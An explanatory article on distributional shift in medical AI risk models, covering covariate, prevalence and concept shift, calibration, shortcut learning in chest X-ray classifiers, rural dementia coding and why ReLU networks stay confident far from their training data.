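# Distributional shift in deployed AI models: what it is, how it misleads, and the evidence from rural, long-term and acute care

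## What is distributional shift?

Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to train a predictive model and the data it receives in use. Statisticians usually call it dataset shift or data shift. Hospitals often encounter it because many use models trained on other hospitals' records.

Suppose a teaching hospital in a large city builds a model that estimates each new patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from age, temperature, heart rate and blood tests. A small rural hospital installs the same model. A 71-year-old farmer arrives there with a fever, and the model estimates the risk at 4% because about 4% of city patients with similar records developed sepsis. The farmer's actual risk may be different because of facts the model doesn't take into account, and the estimate would be 4% regardless of them. The farmer may have waited two days longer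 than a city patient would before making the trip. The rural laboratory may use a different blood test. Ambulance crews may drive the sickest people straight to the city, so that the rural ward never sees them.

### What a good test score covers

Developers train a model of this sort on past cases, each with inputs, written x (age, temperature and so on), and an outcome, written y (sepsis or no sepsis). The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the recorded outcomes. The developers then test the model on cases they held back. If those cases come from the same hospital and the same years, a good result is evidence about similar patients at that hospital, but it is very little evidence about the farmer.

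In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey observes that textbook methods assume either that the settings where a model is trained and used match or that a mismatch makes no difference. Amodei, Olah and colleagues write in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that most machine learning systems are implicitly guaranteed to perform well only if the training and test distributions are identical, a condition they call "difficult to check and rare in practice".

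### Three ways for the data to differ

The distribution in question is the joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of every combination of inputs and outcome: how often a hospital sees a feverish 71-year-old with sepsis, how often one without, and so on. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any case in which P(x, y) in training differs from P(x, y) in use. To say which part has changed, one can factorise the joint distribution in two ways:

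P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x)

P(x, y) = P(x | y) P(y)

Here P(x) is the mix of patients, and P(y | x) is the risk of the outcome for a patient with given inputs. P(y) is how common the outcome is, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with the same outcome.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Storkey's example is a model that predicts lung cancer within five years from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily but does not change the risk for someone who still does (Storkey sets aside passive smoking and other complications). A model that captured the true relation would need no correction. But real models are approximations, and one too simple for the true relation tends to fit best where its training cases were dense. A city model trained on very few elderly farmers can therefore be wrong about them even if age and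 fever carry the same risk in both places.

In prevalence shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. People with influenza cough and run a fever in July much as they do in January, but far fewer of the people who cough in July have influenza. Bayes' rule shows what this does to a prediction:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / P(x)

If a disease becomes rarer but its symptoms stay the same, patients with any given set of symptoms are less likely to have it, and a model trained before the change will overstate their risk. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists label shift, target shift and global drift as other names for it.

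In concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, so the same inputs indicate a different risk. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis-alerting model made by Epic Systems, a supplier of health-record software, because it was producing spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), one of whom chairs the committee that made the decision, write in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the Covid-19 pandemic had altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They also mention a change in patient demographics, so this was probably not purely concept shift. Their letter gives no alert counts, so it is good evidence that the hospital switched the model off but weaker evidence of how far the model's accuracy had fallen.

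These kinds of shift overlap. Prevalence shift also changes P(y | x), as Bayes' rule has just shown, so *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) classifies a change in prevalence as concept drift. Keeping the two separate is more useful because they need different fixes. If a disease has only become rarer, correcting for the new base rate may be enough, but if the relationship between fever and the disease has changed, the model has to learn the new relationship.

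Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term covariate shift for problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and prevalence shift for problems where the outcome causes the inputs. They place medical diagnosis usually in the second group, because disease produces symptoms. Hospital risk models tend to combine both kinds of input, such as age, which helps to cause sepsis, and fever, which sepsis causes.

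A hospital may also be unable to tell which kind of shift it has, because on the day it installs a model it has plenty of inputs but no outcomes. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift. Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption "untestable" and worry that relying on it could lead to silent failures. Both factors can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues mention this case for completeness, describing it as rarer than the other kinds and so hard that they considered it impossible to solve. It seems unlikely to be rare in medicine, where moving a model from a city hospital to a rural one can change the patients, the disease rates and the laboratory at once.

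Drift is distributional shift that develops over time at one site. The Michigan case was drift, though it was abrupt. The farmer's case is not drift, because the two hospitals differ on the day of installation and neither need have changed. The distinction matters because a hospital can compare a drifting model with that model's earlier record there, but a newly installed model has no local record.

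Official usage is looser. The FDA, the US medical device regulator, defines "data drift" in its glossary as a change over time in the inputs a deployed model receives, but its examples include differences in medical practice between training and clinical use. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, a report for a working group that the UK regulator hosted, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) use "drift" only for change over time. They divide it into covariate, target and concept drift. Target drift corresponds to prevalence shift.

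### How to tell whether a model still works

A shift may do a great deal of damage or none, and performance has several parts that can move separately. Suppose the sepsis model raises an alert whenever its estimate passes a set threshold, and that 1,000 patients are admitted, of whom 100 develop sepsis. These counts are invented:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 90 | 170 |
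| No alert | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. A nurse who answers an alert on this ward will find sepsis slightly less than half the time, even though sensitivity and specificity are fairly high.

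Positive predictive value depends on how common the outcome is. If sepsis becomes rarer, there are fewer true alerts, but the many patients without it still produce false ones, so positive predictive value can fall even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, cites preliminary results from a large study of the Apple Watch, in which follow-up with an electrocardiogram patch confirmed only 34% of the watch's alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. That figure is rough because the rhythm comes and goes, so a later patch can miss an episode that really happened. Challen also quotes a concern that many wearers are young and at low risk, a group in which one would expect a larger share of alerts to be false.

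All three measures depend on the chosen threshold, but discrimination does not. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients who have the outcome above those who do not, and researchers usually report it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For a sepsis model, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

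Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten has the outcome. A model can lose its calibration without losing its discrimination. If every risk from a well-calibrated model were halved, the ranking of patients would stay the same and the AUROC would not change, but every prediction would be half what it should be. The rural hospital therefore cannot tell from a published AUROC whether the farmer's 4% risk is accurate. Checking this requires external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from a site or period not used in its training.

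### From statistics to patient safety

Researchers studied the problem before they called it "dataset shift". Hidetoshi Shimodaira defined covariate shift in 2000, and *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* grew out of a workshop at a 2006 machine learning conference. The book opens with the example of a spam filter that took years to build, by which time the spam had changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues credit the book with the first use of "dataset shift". When they surveyed the field, they found researchers using "changing environments", "concept drift" and "fracture points" for the same thing, and definitions of covariate shift that contradicted one another. One definition, from an earlier paper co-written by Nitesh Chawla, who also co-wrote the survey, had P(y | x) changing, whereas the usual definition holds it fixed.

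Amodei and colleagues brought distributional shift into AI safety. Their paper sets out research problems concerning accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems, and includes a section called "Robustness to Distributional Change". Statistical work had mostly studied how to keep predictions accurate. Amodei and colleagues wanted a model to perform well on the new distribution often, but also to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person for help. Their examples include a cleaning robot trained on factory floors that ruins an office with harsh chemicals, and a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for a person to check. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) continues this work by trying to match particular causes of shift to particular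 safety problems, such as fairness and security.

Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to medicine in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a paper written for clinical safety staff. Distributional shift comes first in their list of short-term risks. They suggest that clinicians already know it from having to work cautiously outside their comfort zone. A machine learning system can be poor at detecting that the context has changed, and so end up "confidently continuing to make erroneous predictions" on out-of-sample inputs. They use "out-of-sample" for cases unlike those in the training data, whether because the training set was biased, disease patterns changed, or someone applied the system to a different kind of patient. In statistics, the term ordinarily means any case that the developers did not use for fitting.

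Their article is an analysis with no new data, and it cites Amodei and colleagues for the claim about confident error. That paper's evidence comes mainly from speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones but are often still highly confident, as some of its authors had seen in their own work. Applying the claim to medicine in 2019 was therefore a reasonable extrapolation, but it still needed clinical evidence. Challen and colleagues also report that a sepsis system trained in intensive care passed its tests in a community hospital, despite the change of setting.

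### The tank story

Challen and colleagues introduce distributional shift with an anecdote. They write that the US Army once used machine learning to tell photographs of armoured vehicles hidden among trees from photographs of empty forest. The system did well on one set of pictures but no better than chance on the next. All the vehicle pictures had been taken on a sunny day and the empty ones on a cloudy day, and the system had learned to tell sunny pictures from cloudy ones. Brightness in this story is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere.

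The story is a very clear illustration, but it probably never happened. Challen and colleagues present it as an early experiment, citing a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of AI. That article introduces it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications". In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman traces the story and notes that Hubert Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a book published the same year, but dropped the word "legend". Neither text cites a source.

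The essay *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many other versions of the story, which disagree on nearly every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the story is set in the 1960s, the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The photos with tanks are sunny in some versions and cloudy in others. In a version from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the network instead detects a difference in how two rolls of film were developed.

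The story resembles a real project. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall at Philco-Ford built a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no failure. An earlier study from the project describes an image-processing step that removes absolute brightness, which would have made it hard for the system to learn to rely on brightness. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in an email, quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*, that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, after a talk in Los Angeles on detecting tanks, he had suggested that the network had merely learned to separate bright pictures from dim ones, but he does not say that anyone checked.

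Tank-recognition research did take place, and Fredkin recalled much later that there was an objection from the audience at a talk. The essay's suggestion that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's system is a plausible guess. The classified reports leave a small chance that a failure went unpublished, but no one who tells the story has produced a record of it.

The tank anecdote also gives a poor idea of how far performance falls. Its system drops to chance, but the measured cases the essay cites are milder. In 2011, Torralba and Efros tested image classifiers on collections other than the ones they were trained on. One that identified cars fell from 57% to 36%, and no pairing they tried came close to zero. A partial loss like that may be the worse problem on a ward, since staff will soon notice a useless model but may not notice one that has become somewhat worse. Medical examples of shortcuts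 could replace the tank story. Finlayson and colleagues list a model for predicting hip fractures that relied on which scanner and which technician had produced the X-ray.

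## Which differences between care settings make a model wrong, and by how much?

When a model moves from one hospital to another, the kind of error it makes depends on how the two hospitals differ. Some differences can make it wrong by a factor that can be worked out by hand, while others can cause errors that no calculation on the first hospital's data would reveal.

### A rarer or more common disease

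Suppose the city's sepsis model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. On a ward where 20% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 admissions include 200 cases. The model flags 160 of them and 80 of the 800 other patients, so 160 of its 240 alerts are correct, a positive predictive value of 67%. On a ward where 2% have sepsis, 1,000 admissions include 20 cases, and the model flags 16 of them and 98 of the 980 other patients. Only 16 of those 114 alerts are correct, or 14%, so nurses on the second ward get about six false alarms for every true one, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both wards.

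A high positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct) can simply mean that the disease is common at that hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a model on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and set its threshold at each hospital to catch 95% of pneumonia cases. At the NIH, where 1.2% of X-rays were positive for pneumonia, 1.5% of alerts were correct. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% were positive, 40.1% of alerts were correct, even though the model ranked patients there somewhat worse (an AUROC of 0.695, against 0.750 at the NIH).

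Predicted risks go wrong too, and here there is an exact correction. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

P(y=1 | x) / P(y=0 | x) = [P(x | y=1) / P(x | y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)]

The first bracket compares how typical a patient's findings are of people with the disease and of people without it. The second is the prior odds, meaning the odds of disease on the ward as a whole. If P(x | y) is the same in both hospitals, the first bracket does not change, and so:

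new odds = old odds × new prior odds ÷ old prior odds

If the model gives a patient a 50% risk, the patient's odds are 1. The prior odds are 0.25 at 20% prevalence and 0.0204 at 2%. The corrected odds are therefore 1 × 0.0204 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.082, which is a risk of about 7.5%. Without the correction, the model overstates this patient's risk nearly sevenfold. The correction keeps patients in the same order, so it does not change the AUROC.

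Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, say that differences in prevalence are easy to accommodate, at least in simple linear models. I would add that this requires P(x | y) to be unchanged, and in practice it often isn't.

Differences in disease severity are one reason a model can be wrong in a new care setting. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) points out that people admitted to hospital are usually sicker than people who see a general practitioner, who tend to be earlier in the course of a disease. Early cases look more like healthy people, so a model trained on hospital patients will probably miss more of them, and correcting for the base rate will not fix this.

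The correction can also count the same fact twice. As Lasko and colleagues observe, the underlying difference between places is how common a disease's causes are, and a model may already have some of those causes among its inputs. Suppose that patients under 70 have a 2% risk of sepsis and older patients a 10% risk, in city and country alike, and that the model predicts exactly this. Three-quarters of the city's patients are under 70, so its overall rate is 4%. Three-quarters of the rural patients are older, so the rural rate is 8%. The model is right in both places and needs no correction, but the formula would roughly double the odds and raise an older patient's predicted risk from 10% to 19%. A hospital therefore has to know why its disease rate differs before it applies the formula.

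### Patients the model has seldom seen

The age example is a case of covariate shift. The shift does no harm there because the model has the relationship between age and the outcome right, but it can do harm when a model only approximates that relationship.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true risk of sepsis in feverish patients of a given age is the same everywhere: 4% at age 50, 5% at 60, 7% at 70, 12% at 80 and 25% at 90. A developer fits a straight line to data from city patients, nearly all of them between 50 and 70. The line is off by no more than about a third of a percentage point within that range, but at 90 it gives a risk of about 10% instead of 25%. The city hospital will hardly notice because it has few patients that old, but a rural ward with many of them will miss a lot of sepsis.

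According to *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, a chest X-ray system's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.831 in the training setting to 0.653 at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. Many of the abnormal X-rays it missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, and only 0.46% of the training examples had that label. The developers think this shortage of examples is the likely reason.

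The fall in F1 at the hospital probably has more than one cause. Abnormal X-rays made up 48.4% of the training data but 27.9% of the hospital's X-rays, and a lower share reduces positive predictive value and therefore F1. If sensitivity and positive predictive value both started at 0.831, and sensitivity and specificity then stayed the same, the change in prevalence alone would lower F1 to about 0.74, accounting for about half of the fall. The hospital's radiologists also had clinical information that the system lacked.

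Skin-lesion classifiers show a larger drop. The review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across diagnoses) was 82.0% on familiar images and 58.8% on a set chosen to look more like ordinary clinical practice. The algorithm had particular difficulty with diagnoses absent from its training data. The review also describes a test in which dermatology systems did worse on darker skin and on uncommon diseases. Further training on suitable images narrowed the gap, as one would expect if too little training data caused part of the problem.

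A different mix of patients can also change a model's test score without changing its prediction for any patient. Lasko and colleagues note that some subtypes of a disease are easier to predict than others, so a model can score better at a new hospital just because more patients there have an easier subtype.

### The same findings, a different risk

A common remedy for covariate shift is importance weighting, which counts some training cases more heavily so that the training data resemble the new hospital's patients. In the straight-line example, extra weight on the few 90-year-olds would pull the line towards them.

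Such weighting can't fix concept shift, because each training case keeps the outcome it had at the old hospital. If 4 out of 100 city patients with the farmer's record developed sepsis, counting each of the 100 ten times gives 40 out of 1,000, which is still 4%. If the rural risk is really 9% because people there wait longer to come in, that figure can come only from rural outcomes or outside knowledge of the delay.

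Differences in treatment often make a model wrong. A table in *Against reflexive recalibration* describes a model for delirium in intensive care that overestimated the risk in a multinational study. Differences in admission policy and sedation could explain the error, since sedation affects the risk of delirium. In *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a cardiovascular model whose predictions became miscalibrated over time, probably because more people were taking statins. In both cases, patients with the same inputs could have different risks, because the model had no input for the difference in care.

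A much-discussed pneumonia model from 1997 shows how predictions can depend on the care patients usually receive. Pneumonia patients who also had asthma were more likely to survive, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Lasko and colleagues argue that people have mistaken this case for a machine learning error. The model estimated survival with the usual hospital care, whereas its users wanted to know who could safely go home. Their argument seems right, but asthma patients would presumably do worse than the model predicts at a small hospital with no intensive care unit. At least one published predictor does have opposite effects in different care settings.

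### Measurements that change between hospitals

Butler and colleagues open their paper with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs look different there, so they try importance weighting, which barely improves performance. They later find that the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, which gives different readings for the same patient. The right fix is to convert the readings. The equipment difference counts as concept shift because the same reading corresponds to a different risk at each hospital, even if the patients are identical.

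Finlayson and colleagues describe tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Older tests were positive almost only after a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive ones can be positive for various reasons. They also describe a model for predicting death in intensive care that suddenly performed worse when the hospital changed its data software, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers restored the model's performance by modifying its inputs. Lasko and colleagues point out that two hospitals may use different codes for equivalent laboratory tests, so a model that looks up one hospital's code finds no results at the other.

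Clinicians often order a test because they suspect that something is wrong, so a model can learn from whether a test was ordered as well as from its result. Finlayson and colleagues cite research in which the timing of a laboratory order was often more useful to a model than the result. Suppose the city's doctors measure lactate, a marker of poor circulation, only when a patient worries them. A missing lactate value then suggests a low risk. At the rural hospital, it may only mean that the laboratory closes at night, and the model will underestimate the risk of patients who arrive at that time. If a hospital instead measures lactate in every patient it admits, the model can overestimate everyone's risk.

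In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) took an academic hospital's model for predicting unplanned readmissions and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which serves many poor and uninsured patients. They had 7,468 records from the academic hospital and 6,515 from the safety-net hospital, with 27 input variables. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's data.

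SHIFT, their method for tracing such losses, flagged the number of emergency department visits. The researchers found that the two hospitals extracted that number from their records differently. Once they corrected the extraction, covariate shift no longer caused a statistically significant loss in any subgroup. SHIFT had also detected concept shift, and the researchers don't report whether the correction reduced that too, so it may have solved only part of the problem. Still, the correction took much less work than training a new model, and nobody would have found the extraction difference by looking at average accuracy.

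Sometimes the definition of the outcome changes. According to Lasko and colleagues, the measured performance of Epic's sepsis model dropped at least partly because outside evaluators defined sepsis more carefully than the company had. Billing rules can also change which cases are recorded. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study of what happened after the US introduced new payment codes for sepsis. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. This suggests that hospitals had begun to record milder cases. A model tested against those records would appear to underestimate sepsis, even if the condition had not become more common.

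Outcomes based on laboratory values may be more stable than those based on discharge codes. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, calibration shifted for the delirium and sepsis models, which took their outcomes from discharge codes. The researchers suspect that the shift came from the codes, which they contrast with the laboratory criteria they used for kidney injury, but they did not test this explanation thoroughly.

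### Diagnosis codes where specialists are scarce

Dementia is a good test of how much a diagnosis code can vary, because it is hard to diagnose and the diagnosis often depends on a specialist. *Quantifying Diagnostic Signal Decay in Dementia* (Spoto, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined about 3 million hospital stays by 1.8 million older Americans with a dementia code. More than 75% of the stays had a non-specific code such as "unspecified dementia". Patients with a specific code for Alzheimer's disease often received a vaguer one at a later stay, although codes would ideally become more specific over time.

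The researchers then measured how closely each county's sequence of codes resembled the national pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. More rural counties scored lower, by about 0.02 for each additional ten percentage points of rural population, after adjustment for other county characteristics. Among states, Montana scored 0.77 and Florida 1.00.

These scores measure similarity to the national pattern, not accuracy. A county with excellent specialists could score low because its codes are unusually precise. Many rural counties also have few patients, which makes their estimates noisier and would tend to lower their scores. *Performance of ICD10 Code-Based Dementia Case Definition* (2026) tests accuracy more directly by comparing Medicare diagnoses with a survey-based classification of the same people. The diagnoses identified only 50% of those with dementia, with a specificity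 of 97%. Sensitivity was higher in urban settings.

Differences in how often doctors record a diagnosis can mislead a hospital that tests a model. Suppose 10% of older people have dementia everywhere, but doctors record 60% of cases in cities and 40% in rural areas. If no one is wrongly recorded as having dementia, a model trained on city records will predict a rate of 6%, while the rate in rural records will be 4%. The model will appear to overestimate rural dementia even though it underestimates the true rate. Adjusting it to match the rural records would make it less accurate.

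Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Signal Fidelity Index-Aware Calibration for Dementia Predictions Across Heterogeneous Real-World Data*, propose to score the quality of each patient's record and adjust the prediction accordingly. Their Signal Fidelity Index has six components: how specific the codes are, how stable they are between visits, how varied they are, whether they come from suitable care settings, whether the patient's medication matches them, and whether the disease follows a consistent course. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Diagnostic Signal Decay and the Signal Fidelity Index* (2025) gives the formula:

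adjusted prediction = raw prediction × [1 + α × (S − R) / R]

Here S is the patient's index (the average of the six components), R is a reference average, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. With α = 2 and R = 0.6, a raw prediction of 20% falls to 10% for a patient with an index of 0.45 and rises to 40% for a patient with an index of 0.9. At an index of 0.9, a raw prediction of 60% would become 120%, so the result is better read as a score than as a probability.

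On 2,500 simulated datasets, Cheng and colleagues found that the adjustment raised sensitivity by 32.5% and balanced accuracy by 10.3%. They call the method label-free because a new hospital can use it without recorded outcomes, but someone must first choose α for each disease using labelled data. They also call real-world validation essential.

The adjustment may also go in the wrong direction for rural patients. It lowers the prediction when a record is poor, but a rural patient with a poor record may well have undiagnosed dementia. Massachusetts General Hospital illustrates the need for the index with a hypothetical model moved from Boston to rural Mississippi. In the county study by Spoto and colleagues, however, Mississippi as a whole scored 0.99, one of the closest matches to the national pattern.

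### Shortcuts

The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues is the best-known demonstration of a shortcut in medical AI. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested each on patients it had not seen. These are the AUROCs:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
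|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the combined test, but 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. Pneumonia was nearly thirty times as common in the Mount Sinai images as in the NIH images, so a model could do well on the combined test by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-ray, scored 0.861. A separate model identified NIH and Mount Sinai images correctly more than 99.9% of the time. It did so partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient, though most regions of the image were enough by themselves.

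To test the explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the model scored 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the combined test and 0.641 in Indiana.

This is strong evidence that a shortcut can inflate a model's test score at the hospitals where it was trained. The evidence that the shortcut harms performance elsewhere is weaker, because the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the true value of the 0.641 score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73. In the main experiment, the model trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana. The hospitals also labelled their images differently. Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist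 mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which explains some of the difference in prevalence. The 2018 study used a network that is small by current standards and images of 224 by 224 pixels, so its exact scores are a poor guide to newer systems.

Later studies found shortcuts in other areas. Finlayson and colleagues describe how the hip-fracture model that depended on scanner type performed significantly worse when researchers compared patients whose scanners and other circumstances were similar. They also cite a commercial melanoma detector whose specificity differed by up to 40% depending on whether a surgeon had marked the skin with a pen. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUROC. Those losses could have many causes besides shortcuts, including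 different scanners and patients.

Some shortcuts that a model learns at one hospital also work at others. Patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube when they are X-rayed, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Zech and colleagues warn that, because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, such a model might pass a test on another hospital's data and still miss the untreated patients who need it most.

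Lasko and colleagues object to treating shortcuts as cheating. Radiologists also want to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and a model that infers this from the image is using real information. This argument is reasonable for a model that stays in one hospital. It is weaker for a model bought from elsewhere, because the same type of scanner may serve a different ward in the buying hospital.

### Recognising the cause

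Butler and colleagues think most shifts in healthcare are joint shifts, which combine several of these differences, but they give no count. The combined loss in performance can be large. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a safety-net hospital, and a system for diagnosing childhood cataracts whose accuracy fell from over 98% in a pilot study to under 89% in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. We can't tell from these figures which differences caused the drops.

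*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* includes a checklist for narrowing this down. Its 14 questions cover changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. For most of them it gives one task to the committee that oversees a hospital's AI and another to the clinicians who use it. The committee might compare the hospital's scanners with those the model expects, for example, while clinicians report predictions that have stopped making sense. The checklist is expert advice, and the letter gives no trial of whether hospitals that use it catch more failures. Its main examples match the kinds of shift as follows:

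| Difference | Kind of shift | Typical error | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease is rarer or more common, or varies by season | Prevalence shift | Risks too high where it is rarer, too low where it is more common | Predictions miss in the same direction for most patients, or at the same time each year |
| An urban hospital acquires rural practices | Covariate shift, often with others | Wrong risks for groups that were rare in training | Errors cluster in one group of patients |
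| A model moves from a specialist centre to community care | Usually several at once | Poorer ranking and wrong risks | Clinicians find the predictions less sensible than before |
| A new treatment becomes standard | Concept shift | Risks too high if the treatment works | The gap between predicted and observed rates grows as more patients receive it |
| A new scanner, laboratory test or record system arrives | Concept shift through measurement | Wrong risks for everyone measured in the new way | Inputs or predictions jump on the day of the change |
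| Doctors order a test routinely instead of on suspicion | Concept shift through measurement | Risks too high if the model treats the order as a warning | More tests, with a larger share of normal results |
| Billing rules or disease definitions change | Concept shift through the outcome | The model seems to over- or underestimate the disease | Recorded diagnoses jump while patients look much the same |
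| The model relies on a scanner, marker or ward | Concept shift through a shortcut | Good results at home and worse ones elsewhere | Predictions differ between machines for similar patients |

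## Why does the model stay confident, and why do people believe it?

A risk model can be wrong about many patients at a new hospital and still make predictions as confident as those it made at the hospital where it was trained. The usual formulas for calculating a predicted probability have no term for how closely a patient resembles the training cases.

### What a predicted probability measures

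Logistic regression is one of the simplest kinds of risk model. It adds up the weighted inputs to get a number called the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, and then converts the logit into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

Suppose a city hospital predicts sepsis from a single blood marker, x. All its training patients had values between 20 and 100, and the fitted model is:

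logit = −4 + 0.05x

This is the same as 0.05 × (x − 80). At x = 80 the predicted risk is 50%, which makes 80 the boundary between patients who probably have sepsis and patients who probably don't. The prediction depends only on which side of that boundary a patient is and how far away:

| x | Logit | Predicted risk | Any training patients there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | No |
| 20 | −3 | 4.7% | Yes |
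| 80 | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| 100 | 1 | 73% | Yes |
| 200 | 6 | 99.8% | No |

The hospital had no data for the two most confident predictions. The true risk at 200 might be 99.8%, but it might also level off at 80%, or values that high might usually come from some other disease. If a rural laboratory uses a test that reads twice as high, a patient whose value would have been 100 in the city gets 200, and that patient's predicted risk rises from 73% to 99.8%.

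Statisticians can attach a confidence interval to a logistic prediction. The interval widens away from the training data, but it still assumes that the fitted straight line continues there. Suppose the average training patient has x = 60, where the logit has a standard error of 0.1, and the slope has a standard error of 0.01. At x = 200 the standard error of the logit is then about 1.4, and the 95% interval for the risk runs from 96% to nearly 100%. This interval allows for error in the slope, but nobody has checked that the line stays straight as far as 200.

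Extrapolation is only part of the problem. If the feverish farmer is at higher risk because of waiting two days to come in, the farmer's record may look just like those of many city patients, so even a perfect test for unfamiliar inputs wouldn't flag it. Such a test can help with covariate shift and some changes in measurement, but it can't detect concept shift when the inputs look normal.

### Neural networks far from their training data

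Neural networks can fit curves that a logistic regression can't, but many of them become linear far from their training data. ReLU networks, a common kind, are built from units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Because each unit is linear on either side of zero, the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the inputs.

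Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what follows from this. Take any input and multiply all its values by a growing number α. Beyond some point the input enters one last region and never leaves it. There, the gap between the scores of two classes is:

gap = α × c + d

Here c and d are constants. Unless c is zero, the gap grows without limit, and the probability of the leading class approaches 100%. The blood-marker model, which has one input and one region, behaves the same way.

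The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights in the region, which is true of practically any trained network, and its result holds for almost every direction. It also requires that the inputs can grow without limit. This condition matters most in medicine, because pixel values and heart rates are bounded. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason. The theorem explains why confidence can rise as a case becomes stranger, but a given network's confidence about a rural patient has to be measured.

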